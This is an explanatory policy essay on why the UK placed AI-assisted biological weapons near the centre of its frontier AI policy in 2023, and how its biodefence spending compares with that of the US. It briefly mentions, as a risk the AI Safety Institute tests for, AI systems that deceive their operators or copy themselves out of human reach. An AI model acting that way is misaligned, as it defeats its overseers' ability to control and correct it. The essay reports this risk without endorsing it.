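# Why the UK put biological misuse near the centre of AI policy with a smaller biodefence apparatus than the US

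## What could explain the UK's concern with AI and biological weapons?

Since 2023 the British government has treated the risk of people using advanced AI to make chemical or biological weapons as one of its main reasons for acting on AI. In November 2023 it opened the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests the newest AI models. The government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed help with "biological or chemical science" among the first abilities its staff would test for. Also that November, governments at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park signed a declaration that named cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields of special concern.

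The UK put biological misuse near the centre of its AI policy with a far smaller biodefence apparatus than the US has. A country's biodefence apparatus is the agencies, laboratories, staff, laws and budgets it uses to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Much of the American apparatus dates from 2001, when someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and newsrooms. Enemark writes in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that annual US spending on biodefence then rose enormously, and that the work spread from the armed forces to a variety of other agencies.

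The UK gave AI and biological weapons a prominent place in policy despite having a much smaller biodefence apparatus than the US. This is puzzling if governments take up the risks they are equipped to handle, because the US should then have been the most concerned. The US did act on the risk. In 2023 a presidential order on AI required federally funded researchers to use DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) presents this as a first step towards a general rule. Prominence here means how high a priority a risk is in official policy, as indicated by stated priorities, institutions, staff and money, though these indicators may not agree.

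### The risk and the British bodies that deal with it

The British government uses "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Bletchley declaration, as quoted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes these as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the best of the day. It also includes some specialised systems that could do harm. Because the standard moves as models improve, a frontier model of 2023 is ordinary, or worse, in 2026.

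Chemical and biological misuse means deliberately using AI to help obtain, design or make chemical or biological weapons. It involves two quite different kinds of software. Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, drew a distinction between them that later writers have kept.

Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text. The danger is that they make knowledge more accessible by gathering what is scattered, explaining it to beginners and pointing out what beginners did not know to ask. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Its chief scientist seems not to have understood the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, which a 2023 chatbot could have explained to him. The chatbot could not have given him the laboratory skill that comes only from practice,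 though Sandbrink thought later models might well pass on the undocumented tricks that one colleague can explain to another.

Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, and help to design new proteins or, in time, perhaps whole organisms. They are made for people who already have considerable expertise, and they increase the maximum harm those people could do. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also distinguishes these tools from chatbots, and reports assessments that chatbots are "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Officials can ask the few companies that make the leading general-purpose models for access, but universities and firms often publish design tools for anyone to download. An institute that tests frontier models is therefore mainly examining chatbots.

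In 2023 there was little evidence for the risks, which Sandbrink called "still largely speculative". He cites an exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and came away with four candidate pandemic pathogens and some ideas about how to get hold of them. No control group tried the same task with a search engine, so the exercise could not measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a firmer result from a trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which its Claude Opus 4 model raised people's performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons 2.53-fold. Anthropic published that trial in May 2025, eighteen months after the UK had made biological misuse a priority, so the government was not acting on a measurement of that kind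 in 2023.

Several British bodies may have shaped the UK's concern with AI and biological weapons. No 10 is the prime minister's office, and the Cabinet Office coordinates policy, including security policy, across departments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for AI and houses the AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. Ministers gave the institute its current name on 14 February 2025. AISI is not a regulator and does not decide whether a company may release a model. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science agency, runs Porton Down, the Wiltshire site where government scientists study chemical and biological weapons to defend against them.

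In AISI's founding paper, the UK government argued that only governments can test AI for dangers to national security, because the testers need access to very sensitive knowledge. Dstl might matter for this reason, since it is based at Porton Down, which holds a good part of Britain's sensitive knowledge about chemical and biological weapons.

### The institutional-readiness thesis

The British state may already have had the institutions it needed to respond. The "institutional-readiness thesis" is a label for a family of arguments of this kind, though the writers who come closest to it do not use the name. According to these arguments, officials who already have a category for a threat, such as "chemical and biological weapons", recognise a new development as a case of that threat, while colleagues without the category would see a curiosity. They know which experts to ask, and the experts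 can tell them fairly quickly whether the worry is sound. Somebody also has the legal powers and the budget to act on their advice. If any of these is missing, action on the risk is delayed until someone puts it in place.

AISI's founding paper is evidence against the thesis as stated. Its four areas for early tests include loss of control, meaning AI systems that deceive their operators or copy themselves to where people cannot reach them. No ministry had a long-established group of experts on that risk, so existing expertise was not required for a risk to make the list. Such expertise may still have determined which tests the institute could run early and well.

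Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which some problems, and not others, get a government's attention. The standard account of it comes from a 1984 book by John Kingdon. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) describes three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, attention lurches to an issue, often after a striking event. In the policy stream, specialists slowly develop solutions, sometimes years before anyone wants them. In the politics stream, those in power acquire a motive and an opportunity to act. Policy changes markedly only when the three meet, in a brief "window of opportunity". Policy entrepreneurs try to bring the streams together. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) defines them as people who invest considerable time, energy and resources in getting a change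 onto the agenda. Kingdon thought their power was limited and compared them to surfers waiting for a wave.

Kingdon wrote about Washington, but later scholars have adapted his theory to parliamentary systems, where parties carry more weight than interest groups or the national mood. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg review this work in *Alive and Kicking at 40* and describe two further roles that fit the British case. Problem brokers persuade policymakers to see a condition as a public problem, and political entrepreneurs are ministers or parliamentarians who take up someone else's idea and get it adopted. An adviser with a biosecurity background could have been a problem broker, and a prime minister a political entrepreneur, since neither role depends on having biodefence laboratories.

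In Kingdon's scheme, readiness belongs to the policy stream, since a laboratory with trained staff is a solution that already exists. Readiness also matters in Thomas Birkland's work on focusing events, the crises and accidents that push an issue forward. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports Birkland's finding that such events do not open a policy window by themselves. Much depends on the policy field and its existing organisational capacity.

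For AI the obvious event was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, called "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to AISI's founding paper. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that policymakers often act on AI only after a release or a demonstration takes them by surprise. ChatGPT's release helps to explain why the priority dates from 2023 and not 2019, but it cannot explain a difference between the UK and the US, because it surprised both governments on the same day. Birkland's prior capacity might explain that difference. But this capacity includes organised groups ready to mobilise, which can be outside the state, so a network of biosecurity researchers with friends in government would serve as well as a defence laboratory.

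A large organisation may also fail to use the capacity it has. Smith (2014), in *American Biodefense*, argues that the US military neglected defence against biological weapons because of the ideas it held. He explains on the blog Page 99 Test, in *Frank L. Smith III's American Biodefense* (2014), that an organisation's frame is the stock of ideas its members use to solve problems, and that the frame of the armed forces concerns projectiles and explosives. Disease works slowly and out of sight, and commanders relied on stereotypes to deal with it. They grouped biological weapons under labels such as "weapons of mass destruction", assumed that they were much like chemical ones, and treated experience with chemicals as expertise in biology. In the 1990s they planned to vaccinate the entire force against anthrax, then only the troops in the Persian Gulf and Korea, and finally only those in the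 Gulf. Civilian health officials, who thought in terms of disease, gave biodefence much more support.

Smith tests this against two rival accounts, described in *American Biodefense*, a review for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. In the realist account, governments respond to credible threats, while in the bureaucratic account, support rises and falls with turf fights between agencies. *The Shaping of United States Biodefense Posture*, a dissertation, applies similar theories to the history of the US biological programme and finds traces of all of them, with a "chemical frame" the strongest influence.

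Kavita Berger, a biosecurity scientist, was less convinced by Smith's book. In her review for the Arms Control Association, *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), she objected that he had inferred motives from documents without checking them with military and political experts of the period, and that he made too little of the army's own institute for infectious diseases. She also argued that Washington knew far less about the Soviet weapons programme than he supposed. This last objection is the most serious, because if commanders had little evidence of the threat, their neglect can be explained without a theory of frames. A more modest claim still holds, which is that leaders can overlook a threat even when their organisation has laboratories and a budget for it.

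A British official who classes AI-assisted attacks as "chemical and biological weapons" may also carry over old assumptions about those weapons. One such assumption, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, is that the expertise for a biological attack is rare and slow to acquire. Scientists who have spent their careers on state weapons programmes might be the slowest to worry about a beginner using a chatbot. AISI's founding paper gives chemical weapons as an example of misuse and then refers to "biological or chemical science" together. Smith distrusts this kind of grouping, though Berger would reply that the two sciences are converging.

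### What one country can show

The strongest version of the thesis is that a government will give AI-assisted biological weapons much prominence only if it has a large biodefence apparatus. One clear exception would refute this, and Britain looks like one. Defenders of the thesis can reply that Britain's apparatus is large enough, since few countries have anything like Porton Down, or that the British priority is mostly talk. Both replies depend on facts about money and staff, and the first also requires a definition of "large" that was not chosen after seeing the British budget.

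A more modest version of this explanation is that a small core of experts is enough to make a government pay attention to the risk. Britain fits this version but supports it only weakly, because testing it would require looking for other countries that had such experts and paid the risk little attention. Scientists had also worked at Porton Down for more than a century by 2023, so their presence alone cannot explain a change in policy. If their expertise contributed, it did so together with something new, such as the release of ChatGPT or a prime minister who cared about the risk.

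Another possible view is that a larger biodefence apparatus tends to make biological misuse more prominent in policy. Enemark's work gives this some support, since the agencies that took up biodefence after 2001 also promoted it, although they did so after an attack. A tendency can hold despite exceptions, and Britain and the United States are only one pair. They also differ in much besides biodefence, including their systems of government and the number of leading AI companies they host. Britain isn't a random sample either, because it attracts study for looking unusual. The comparison should therefore lower confidence in the tendency only a little.

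The size of a biodefence apparatus may also be a poor measure of how much attention it gives to AI. War on the Rocks (2026), a magazine on defence and strategy, describes American biodefence as "fragmented institutions optimizing for narrow mandates". An apparatus like that can be very big even if no one in it is responsible for AI.

### Ministers, advisers or defence scientists

Comparing countries therefore provides limited evidence, and most of the evidence has to come from the British record. Process tracing, the method used in the dissertation on US biodefence, suits this task. The researcher works out what each explanation implies about the course of events, then looks for evidence that events followed that course. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg warn that case studies in Kingdon's tradition can become story-telling and suffer from confirmation bias, which is a reason to write down the predictions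 before looking for the evidence.

| If the decisive influence was... | Who acted first | Who was in the room | What changed when people left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | No 10 or a minister named the risk before officials or experts pressed it | Ministers and their political staff settled the priorities; experts filled in the detail | The priority faded or shifted with a new prime minister or science secretary |
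| Advisers with biosecurity backgrounds | They raised the risk before ministers did, in terms that official papers later repeated | They briefed ministers or drafted papers when the decisions fell | The priority weakened after they went, even under the same ministers |
| Dstl and Porton Down | Defence scientists linked AI to chemical and biological weapons before the political interest of 2023 | They advised on the choice of risks and designed the first tests | Little, because the staff and programmes outlast governments |

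Only the row for Dstl and Porton Down describes readiness in the strict sense, with the experts already on the state's payroll.

Each of these signs can mislead. On Kingdon's account, ideas circulate for years before a policy window opens, so being first is weak evidence of influence, especially if no minister read the paper. Ministers may also invite experts who already agree with them, so attending meetings does not show that an expert changed policy. Departures should give the clearest test, and the government that set up the institute left office in 2024. But an institute's staff and mission can outlast the ministers who created it, so the priority's survival does not by itself favour Dstl over Downing Street. Advisers also write essays and give interviews, while much of the work at Porton Down is secret, so a lack of public evidence is a weaker reason to rule out Porton Down's influence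 than the advisers'.

The explanations can also be true together. For example, a minister may choose a priority that an adviser suggested and a defence scientist supported. Calling one explanation decisive means claiming that, without it, the UK would have given biological misuse much less priority or none, even if the other explanations still held.

The content of the policy also offers a clue about who shaped it. According to Second Thoughts, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, AI risk researchers start from the ways AI could help someone build a biological weapon, whereas biosecurity practitioners start from whatever most limits such attacks. One limit is that a bomb or a gun is cheaper, quicker and more predictable, and people who want to do harm usually know it. A British programme focused mainly on what a model could teach a novice to make would suggest advisers from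 AI risk, while one that began with who would want such a weapon, and what has usually stopped them, would suggest people who had spent their careers on biological weapons.

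## What place did biological misuse have in UK frontier AI policy in 2023?

Biological misuse barely featured in British AI policy in March 2023. The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which Donelan presented to Parliament on 29 March, dealt mainly with economic growth and everyday uses of AI. Ministers wanted existing regulators to apply five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, and planned no new legislation at first.

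Officials made up six cases to show what could go wrong: a deepfake pornographic video, a chatbot that passes on dangerous advice from the internet, a biased credit-scoring tool, household devices that record private conversations, disinformation that damages trust in democracy, and low-skilled hackers who use a language model for phishing. None involves a biological weapon, and biology appears mostly among the benefits. Officials praised the AI company DeepMind for predicting the structure of almost every known protein, which had already helped research on malaria and antibiotic resistance.

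The only reference to biological danger is in a box about a proposed central team that would monitor risks no single regulator covers. The team would also watch for "high impact but low probability" risks, and officials gave two examples: existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking) and "AI biosecurity risks", which they did not explain. They proposed only to monitor both, and thought it premature to take specific regulatory action on large language models.

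Someone in government was therefore already thinking about AI and biosecurity together in March. The government later gave higher priority to a risk it already knew about. That is a smaller change than discovering a new risk, and it could have happened without new evidence about biology.

The change probably began in the spring. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank concerned with extreme risks, responded to the government's consultation on the white paper, which closed on 21 June. Its response, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), listed heightened concern about "societal-scale risks" among the major developments since March. CLTR was not a neutral observer, because it wanted the government to take such risks seriously, but the government's plans were changing too. In the white paper, ministers had described a new Foundation Model Taskforce that would build British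 capability in large general-purpose models and secure their benefits. By September, the taskforce described its mission as evaluating risk.

### September: biology beside cyber attack

The team published its first progress report on 7 September, the day it became the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Its chair, Ian Hogarth, opened with two examples of how better AI could worsen existing threats. AI that approached human ability at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and AI that became better at "modelling biology" could increase biosecurity threats. The second example suggests biological design tools at least as much as a chatbot that coaches a beginner. Hogarth did not mention bias, jobs or disinformation here, though the Taskforce had arranged outside help with social tests as well as cybersecurity.

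Later in September, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* set out two kinds of risk that the Bletchley summit would cover. The first was misuse, such as help with "biological or cyber-attacks", the development of dangerous technologies or interference with critical systems. The second was loss of control over advanced systems that no longer act as people intend. The document left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other bodies.

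This scope paper is the best evidence of what the government put first in 2023. Officials planning a two-day meeting of about 100 people had to leave things out, whereas a list of concerns can grow without anyone deciding which matters most. Even here, biological attack shared a phrase with cyber attack inside one of the two categories, rather than having a category of its own.

### October: the evidence and the prime minister's speech

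A week before the summit, the government published its analysis of the risks in a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, with two annexes. *Frontier AI* groups the risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control, in that order. Its section on misuse begins with science that people could use to make biological or chemical weapons, then covers cyber attacks and disinformation. The paper was not official policy, so the order is only weak evidence of the government's priorities.

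Its account of the biological risk is more useful. It reports that models could already give people scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions suited to their needs, and had some ability to design experiments and work out why they had failed. A model connected to laboratory robots could direct the experiments itself. Models could also operate specialised biological software for people who would struggle to use it alone. Its examples of such software included AlphaFold2, the DeepMind system behind the protein predictions that ministers had celebrated in March.

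Officials then cautioned that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, that the effect of current systems was "still limited", and that new laboratory work remained difficult. They added that, without a controlled study, it was unclear whether chatbots offered anything beyond a web search. But they thought near-future models might lower some of these barriers.

Officials had firmer evidence on cyber attacks than on biological misuse. They thought current models gave attackers only limited help in both areas, but AI had already helped people create computer viruses that change over time to avoid detection, and criminals were using it to imitate the voices of people their victims trusted. For biology, officials relied much more on expectations of what the next models might do.

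One of the annexes, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, sets out five scenarios for AI in 2030. The other, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, draws partly on intelligence assessments and looks only about eighteen months ahead. It rates digital risks, such as cyber attacks and fraud, as the most likely and the highest in impact up to 2025. It forecasts that, as AI spreads, risks to politics and society will become just as significant.

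The analysts then described six major risks, the last of which was instruction in making weapons, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. They did not say that the list was a ranking, but their judgement about digital risks leaves little doubt that biology wasn't their main worry for those eighteen months. They thought terrorists' need for physical supplies would "almost certainly" (at least 95 per cent on the government's probability scale) continue to hold back sophisticated physical attacks. But they also thought that obstacles such as getting equipment and learning practical skills had been shrinking, and that AI could speed this up. They expected that any extra risk from AI's effect on biotechnology would probably come after 2025.

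Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, put the risks in a very different order in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said the new papers gave "a stark warning", and began with the danger that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. He then listed terrorism, followed by cyber attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse, and finally the loss of human control over AI, which he placed among the "most unlikely but extreme" cases.

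Sunak therefore began with a risk that the intelligence-based annex had put last, although the evidence published alongside his speech did not require him to. He could look further ahead than the annex did, and a leader may reasonably give more weight to an unlikely catastrophe than to common fraud. But severity alone does not explain his order, since he left losing control of AI until last, and that would be worse than almost any single attack. He may have opened with biological weapons because they are both frightening and easy to understand.

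### November: the summit and the new institute

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the same sentence adds that AI might amplify disinformation. The UK government's press release treated all three as matters of particular concern. The declaration does not mention weapons. Its signatories were worried about both misuse and unintended loss of control, so "biotechnology" could cover an accident as well as an attack.

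The declaration is a weaker guide to British priorities than the scope paper, because China, the United States and many others had to accept its wording. Biology was also an easy subject for them to agree on. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Washington think tank CSIS, says that all the countries at Bletchley belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, although Israel had never joined. Cybersecurity was more awkward, because the American debate about it largely concerned China, which was attending the summit.

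François-Philippe Champagne, a Canadian minister, chaired the summit's first roundtable, which was about misuse. According to the UK government's summary of the discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, such as cyber attacks, or to design biological or chemical weapons.

That sentence goes a little further than the discussion paper of the week before, in which officials could not tell whether chatbots offered more than a web search. The summary cites no new study that might have settled the question. It also covers cyber attack and weapons together, so the small increase in danger may have been mostly in cyber attack. The government published the summary as chair of the summit and said that it was not British policy, so it is best read as a record of what participants believed.

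Three other roundtables covered risks from sudden leaps in AI's abilities, loss of control, and AI's effects on society. The last included some subjects that the scope paper had left to others, including threats to democracy and equality.

The new AI Safety Institute's remit also included those subjects. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government made societal impacts, such as bias and loss of privacy, one of the four test areas. The five examples in another area were cyber crime, biological or chemical science, persuasion, disinformation and the acquisition of weapons. The institute's remit was therefore broader than the summit's agenda, and biology was a smaller part of it.

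### How close to the centre was it?

| Document, 2023 | Biology | Cyber attack | Loss of control | Disinformation, bias and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, March | An unlikely risk to monitor | One of six main examples | Existential risk, listed beside biology | Disinformation and bias among the six examples; jobs in the foreword |
| Taskforce report, September | One of two opening examples | The other opening example | Not in the opening | Not in the opening |
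| Scope paper, September | An example of misuse, one of two priorities | In the same phrase as biology | The other priority | Left to other bodies |
| Discussion paper, October | First example of misuse | Second example of misuse | Last of three headings | Bias and jobs under the first heading; disinformation third under misuse |
| Annex B, October | Last of six major risks | First of the six | Not among the six | Disinformation prominent; bias mentioned; jobs absent |
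| Sunak's speech, October | First danger | After terrorism | Last, as the least likely | Disinformation beside cyber attack; bias as a subject for the institute; jobs only as a benefit |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | One of two fields of special concern | The other field | One of two sources of risk | Disinformation in the same sentence; bias in an earlier paragraph; no warning about job losses |
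| Misuse roundtable, November | An example of an easier attack | Another example | Separate roundtable | Separate roundtable on society |
| Institute's founding paper, November | Second of five examples in the first test area | First of the five | Fourth test area | Disinformation in the first area; bias in the second; jobs only in the foreword |

Biological misuse was one of the two or three leading risks in UK frontier AI policy from September 2023 onwards. It was near the centre of that policy, but calling it the centre would be too strong. Every document also included cyber attack, usually with equal weight, and the scope paper gave loss of control equal weight too. Only Sunak put biological misuse ahead of all the other risks.

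The description also fits policy on frontier AI much better than AI policy as a whole, in which growth still came first. Sunak said in his speech that the government had invested £100 million in the Taskforce and was putting almost £1 billion into a supercomputer. Neither his speech nor the other documents break down the £100 million by risk. The evidence that biology was a high priority in 2023 therefore comes from the government's statements and the remits it wrote, without figures for staff or money.

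The government's wording also changed during the year. In March and September officials wrote of "biosecurity" and "biological" attacks and did not mention chemical weapons. From October they usually mentioned biological and chemical weapons together, and in Annex B they added radiological weapons. Smith found the same kind of grouping among American commanders, so security officials may have contributed more to the October papers than to the earlier ones. But a few phrases in a few documents are weak evidence for that, and the discussion paper may simply have had a broader scope.

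### The objection about present harms

Many critics thought the summit focused on the wrong risks. Frank reports that civil rights and labour campaigners feared policymakers were abandoning their causes, and that some saw the narrow scope as a sign that powerful companies had taken over the subject of AI safety. The guest list added to these concerns, because most of the civil society groups that had come to London for the summit were not invited to Bletchley Park and met at the British Library instead.

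Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made a similar point in a speech at the American embassy on the summit's first day, asking whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. Matthew Gill and Paul Shepley of the Institute for Government made a more practical complaint in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence* (2023), arguing that a summit on international risk was no substitute for preparing Britain itself for AI.

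In the scope paper, government officials wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or the loss of work to automation, but thought that existing processes could deal with them better. They pointed to the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, and to the domestic work that had begun with the white paper. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and agreed that the two kinds of work should go on side by side.

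There was a good case for dividing the work in this way. British equality and data protection law already applied to a biased credit-scoring tool. When the UK government founded the institute, it noted that most evaluations of the newest models took place inside the leading AI companies and that governments could not verify the results. The division of resources was harder to justify. The white paper gave regulators principles but no new powers to deal with present harms, while frontier risks had a new state body and £100 million.

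Harris aimed the word "existential" more at fears of losing control of AI than at biological weapons, which have long existed and don't require superintelligence. But her argument applied to biology too, and the government's discussion paper gave it some support. In it, officials described bias and false information from AI as already happening, and the biological danger as mostly still to come.

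## How much smaller is the UK's biodefence apparatus than the US one?

The US federal government spends about fifteen times as much as the UK does on protection against biological threats. It spends about three times as much per person and about twice as much as a share of the economy. The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as biodefence.

### What Britain's £1.5 billion covers

Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, launched the Biological Security Strategy, the cross-government plan against biological threats, on 12 June 2023. The UK government's press release, *Dowden: world-class crisis capabilities* (2023), put spending at more than £1.5 billion a year. The money covers subjects ranging from bioterrorism to pandemics, antibiotic resistance, and animal and plant diseases, as well as research to develop vaccines faster. Most of these subjects have little to do with weapons.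 The release does not divide the total by department or type of threat, so it doesn't show how much Britain spends on defending against deliberate attacks. Britain would presumably pay for much of this work, such as controlling livestock disease, even if nobody had ever made a biological weapon.

The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* implementation report (2026) names a lead department for each of the strategy's 15 goals. The Cabinet Office leads on four: data sharing, exercises, response plans and the Biothreats Radar, a tool that gives officials a shared picture of current outbreaks. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which handles public health emergencies, leads on disease surveillance, diagnostic tests and public information. The Home Office leads on the border, and the environment department leads on cleaning up contaminated places. The Counter-Proliferation and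 Arms Control Centre, a joint unit of several departments, tries to stop states and terrorists from getting biological weapons. The science department leads on "responsible innovation", the goal under which officials list the AI Security Institute's work on biology.

The Ministry of Defence leads on one of the 15, microbial forensics, which means working out where a germ came from and whether someone engineered it. That is a small share for the ministry that owns Porton Down, although officials left some secret work out of the report.

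Ministers have also promised £1.83 billion for a Network of National Biosecurity Centres. According to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, it will link the laboratories of UKHSA, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and Dstl. The Animal and Plant Health Agency's site at Weybridge in Surrey gets £1 billion, and Porton Down gets £580 million for a new laboratory to study protection against biological threats. The remaining £250 million, to be spent during this Parliament, is for a site named in the implementation report as Harwell. This is probably a mistake for Harlow, in Essex, which is listed elsewhere in the report as the site of UKHSA's new centre, while Harwell is listed as the place where Moderna makes vaccines.

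The £1.83 billion is mostly for construction over several years. Some of the Weybridge laboratories should open from 2027, but the full centre will not operate until 2034. Adding the whole sum to the £1.5 billion would therefore greatly exaggerate Britain's annual spending.

### The American bodies and their budgets

Much of the American apparatus belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services. Its preparedness office, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), has $3.69 billion for the 2026 financial year, according to its *Operating Plan for FY 2026* (2026). ASPR's *FY 2025 President's Request* put its staff at about 1,270 full-time posts in 2024. ASPR runs the Strategic National Stockpile of medicines and supplies and contains the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests for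 emergencies. Many of these products have no ordinary market.

Three other health agencies share the work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pay for early research, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a product is safe and effective, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) track outbreaks and fund state and local health departments.

The Pentagon has its own Chemical and Biological Defense Program, which develops detectors, protective clothing and treatments for troops. Six of the program's budget lines, listed in HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program* and its companion pages, total more than $1.1 billion, although they mix requests for 2025 and 2026 and include chemical defence. The army also has a medical research institute for infectious diseases, USAMRIID, at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

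The Department of Homeland Security has a separate biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center. Domestic Preparedness, a trade journal, traces the center to the anthrax letters of 2001, which made 22 people ill and killed five of them. The department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction is responsible for BioWatch, a system for detecting biological attacks in American cities. The Department of Agriculture deals with animal and crop diseases.

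No single official budget covers all of this. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) has the best official figure for part of it. It puts the health department's 2025 spending on medical countermeasures (the vaccines, drugs, tests and equipment that protect people in an emergency) at $6.7 billion. NIH had $2.85 billion of the total, BARDA $2.15 billion, the stockpile $980 million, CDC $440 million and FDA $261 million. The total excludes the Pentagon's programmes and ASPR's work on medical supply chains.

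The broadest recent total for US biodefence funding is $30.276 billion. *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* (Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a CSIS working group, gives this as the funding across the federal government before President Trump's 2026 budget request.

### The comparison worked through

Britain's £1.5 billion is worth $2.03 billion at about $1.36 to the pound, the rate implied by a conversion in BioWorld's *U.S. biodefense is riding on half an aircraft carrier*. BARDA alone had slightly more than that in 2025.

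The $30.3 billion US figure is a closer match to the British one than the $6.7 billion figure, which leaves out the armed forces and farm diseases. The working group behind the larger figure was concerned with natural, accidental and deliberate threats to people, animals and plants, as the British strategy is. The $30.3 billion is 14.9 times the British figure of $2.03 billion.

The US spends about $89 per person on biodefence and the UK about $29, based on populations of roughly 340 million and 69 million. This is about 0.10 per cent of national income in the US and about 0.05 per cent in the UK, based on economies of roughly $30 trillion and $4 trillion.

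These ratios are approximate. The British figure is a minimum from 2023, while the American one describes funding about two years later. If British spending has risen with inflation since 2023, the first ratio is closer to fourteen. Neither total is broken down by programme, so although they cover the same subject, they may not include the same kinds of work. A pound probably also buys more of a scientist's time in Wiltshire than $1.36 does in Maryland, which would make the gap in staff smaller than the gap in spending.

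| What is counted | US | UK | US spending as a multiple of UK spending | Per person | As a share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All biological threats in both countries | $30.3bn | $2.0bn | 15 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, if Congress had made the cuts proposed for 2026 | $26.9bn | $2.0bn | 13 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| The same as the first row, plus all UK health research infrastructure | $30.3bn | $2.9bn | 11 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
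| Only civilian medical countermeasures in the US, but all biological threats in the UK | $6.7bn | $2.0bn | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The third row adds the £606 million a year that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research spends on research facilities and staff, which the implementation report counts towards faster vaccine development. Including all of it is deliberately generous to Britain, because most of the money supports ordinary medical research and some may already be in the £1.5 billion. The US still spends about twice as much per person.

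Britain appears to spend more per person in the last row only because the row compares a narrow American count with a broad British one. Anyone who compares the two governments' headline figures, $6.7 billion and £1.5 billion, will make this mistake.

The American apparatus is much smaller still if we count only programmes that exist for biodefence. Sell and Watson (2013) put the 2014 civilian biodefence budgets of nine federal departments and agencies at $6.69 billion in total. Of this, 88 per cent went to programmes that also served other purposes, such as public health, and only $835 million went to biodefence alone. There is no comparable British figure. The few British sums that clearly concern weapons are small, such as the £5 million for projects in 52 countries to reduce biological threats, though secrecy may hide larger ones.

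### American cuts and reorganisation since 2025

Britain made biological misuse a priority in 2023, before the recent American cuts, so the relevant comparison is with the fuller apparatus the US had then. The gap in working capacity has probably narrowed since, mainly because the US has lost people.

In March 2025 the US health department announced a plan to cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000. *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller, 2025), an article in the insurance magazine Leader's Edge, reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered a 25 per cent cut in CDC's workforce. CDC lost at least 430 posts in global epidemiology and disease surveillance in the first quarter of that year. In August, Kennedy withdrew $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines. According to Friedrichs and colleagues, the administration also closed the biological threats unit in the office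 that oversees the intelligence agencies. The closure may matter more than the unit's size suggests, because the unit watched for other countries' weapons programmes.

Congress protected funding better than staffing. The president's 2026 budget request would have ended ASPR's separate $3.6 billion budget and moved its work to CDC, as Leader's Edge reported. Congress instead raised the health department's total funding by 0.2 per cent from 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and ASPR's budget rose slightly.

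The administration proposed cuts again for 2027. AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026) reports proposed cuts of 12.5 per cent to the health department and $5 billion to NIH, and ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* includes a cut of $355 million. The doctor and writer Jeremy Faust expected Congress to reject the health department's reorganisation for a second time (Faust, 2026, *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*). The 2027 proposal would also move Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction into the department's cybersecurity agency, according to the consultancy CT Strategies.

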